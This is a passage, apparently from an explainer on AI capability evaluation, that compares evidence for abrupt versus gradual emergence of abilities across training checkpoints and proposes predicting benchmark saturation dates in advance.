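| Many saved versions of one model, in the same harness | The odds of success leap at one point in training | The odds grow by a steady factor as the model's index rises |
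| Finer scores from existing replays, such as how many rules a model worked out | These leap too | These improve gradually |
| Several unfamiliar tests that developers have not trained for | All start to rise at the same index | Each starts to rise at a point set by its own difficulty |

Neither explanation accounts for practice on similar games, which could produce a jump at any index. Only the developer could measure the effect of that practice, by training a second copy of the model without such games. Zhao and colleagues' results are also a reason to repeat each training run, since a single run can jump at a random point, but repeating runs would be very expensive for a leading model.

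The most convincing test would be to predict gains before they happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But it also reports that nearly all the known internal warning signs of a jump were found only after the jump had happened. The next time models start out scoring near zero on a benchmark, researchers could fit a curve to the first few scores above chance and publish the date by which they expect the benchmark to be saturated.
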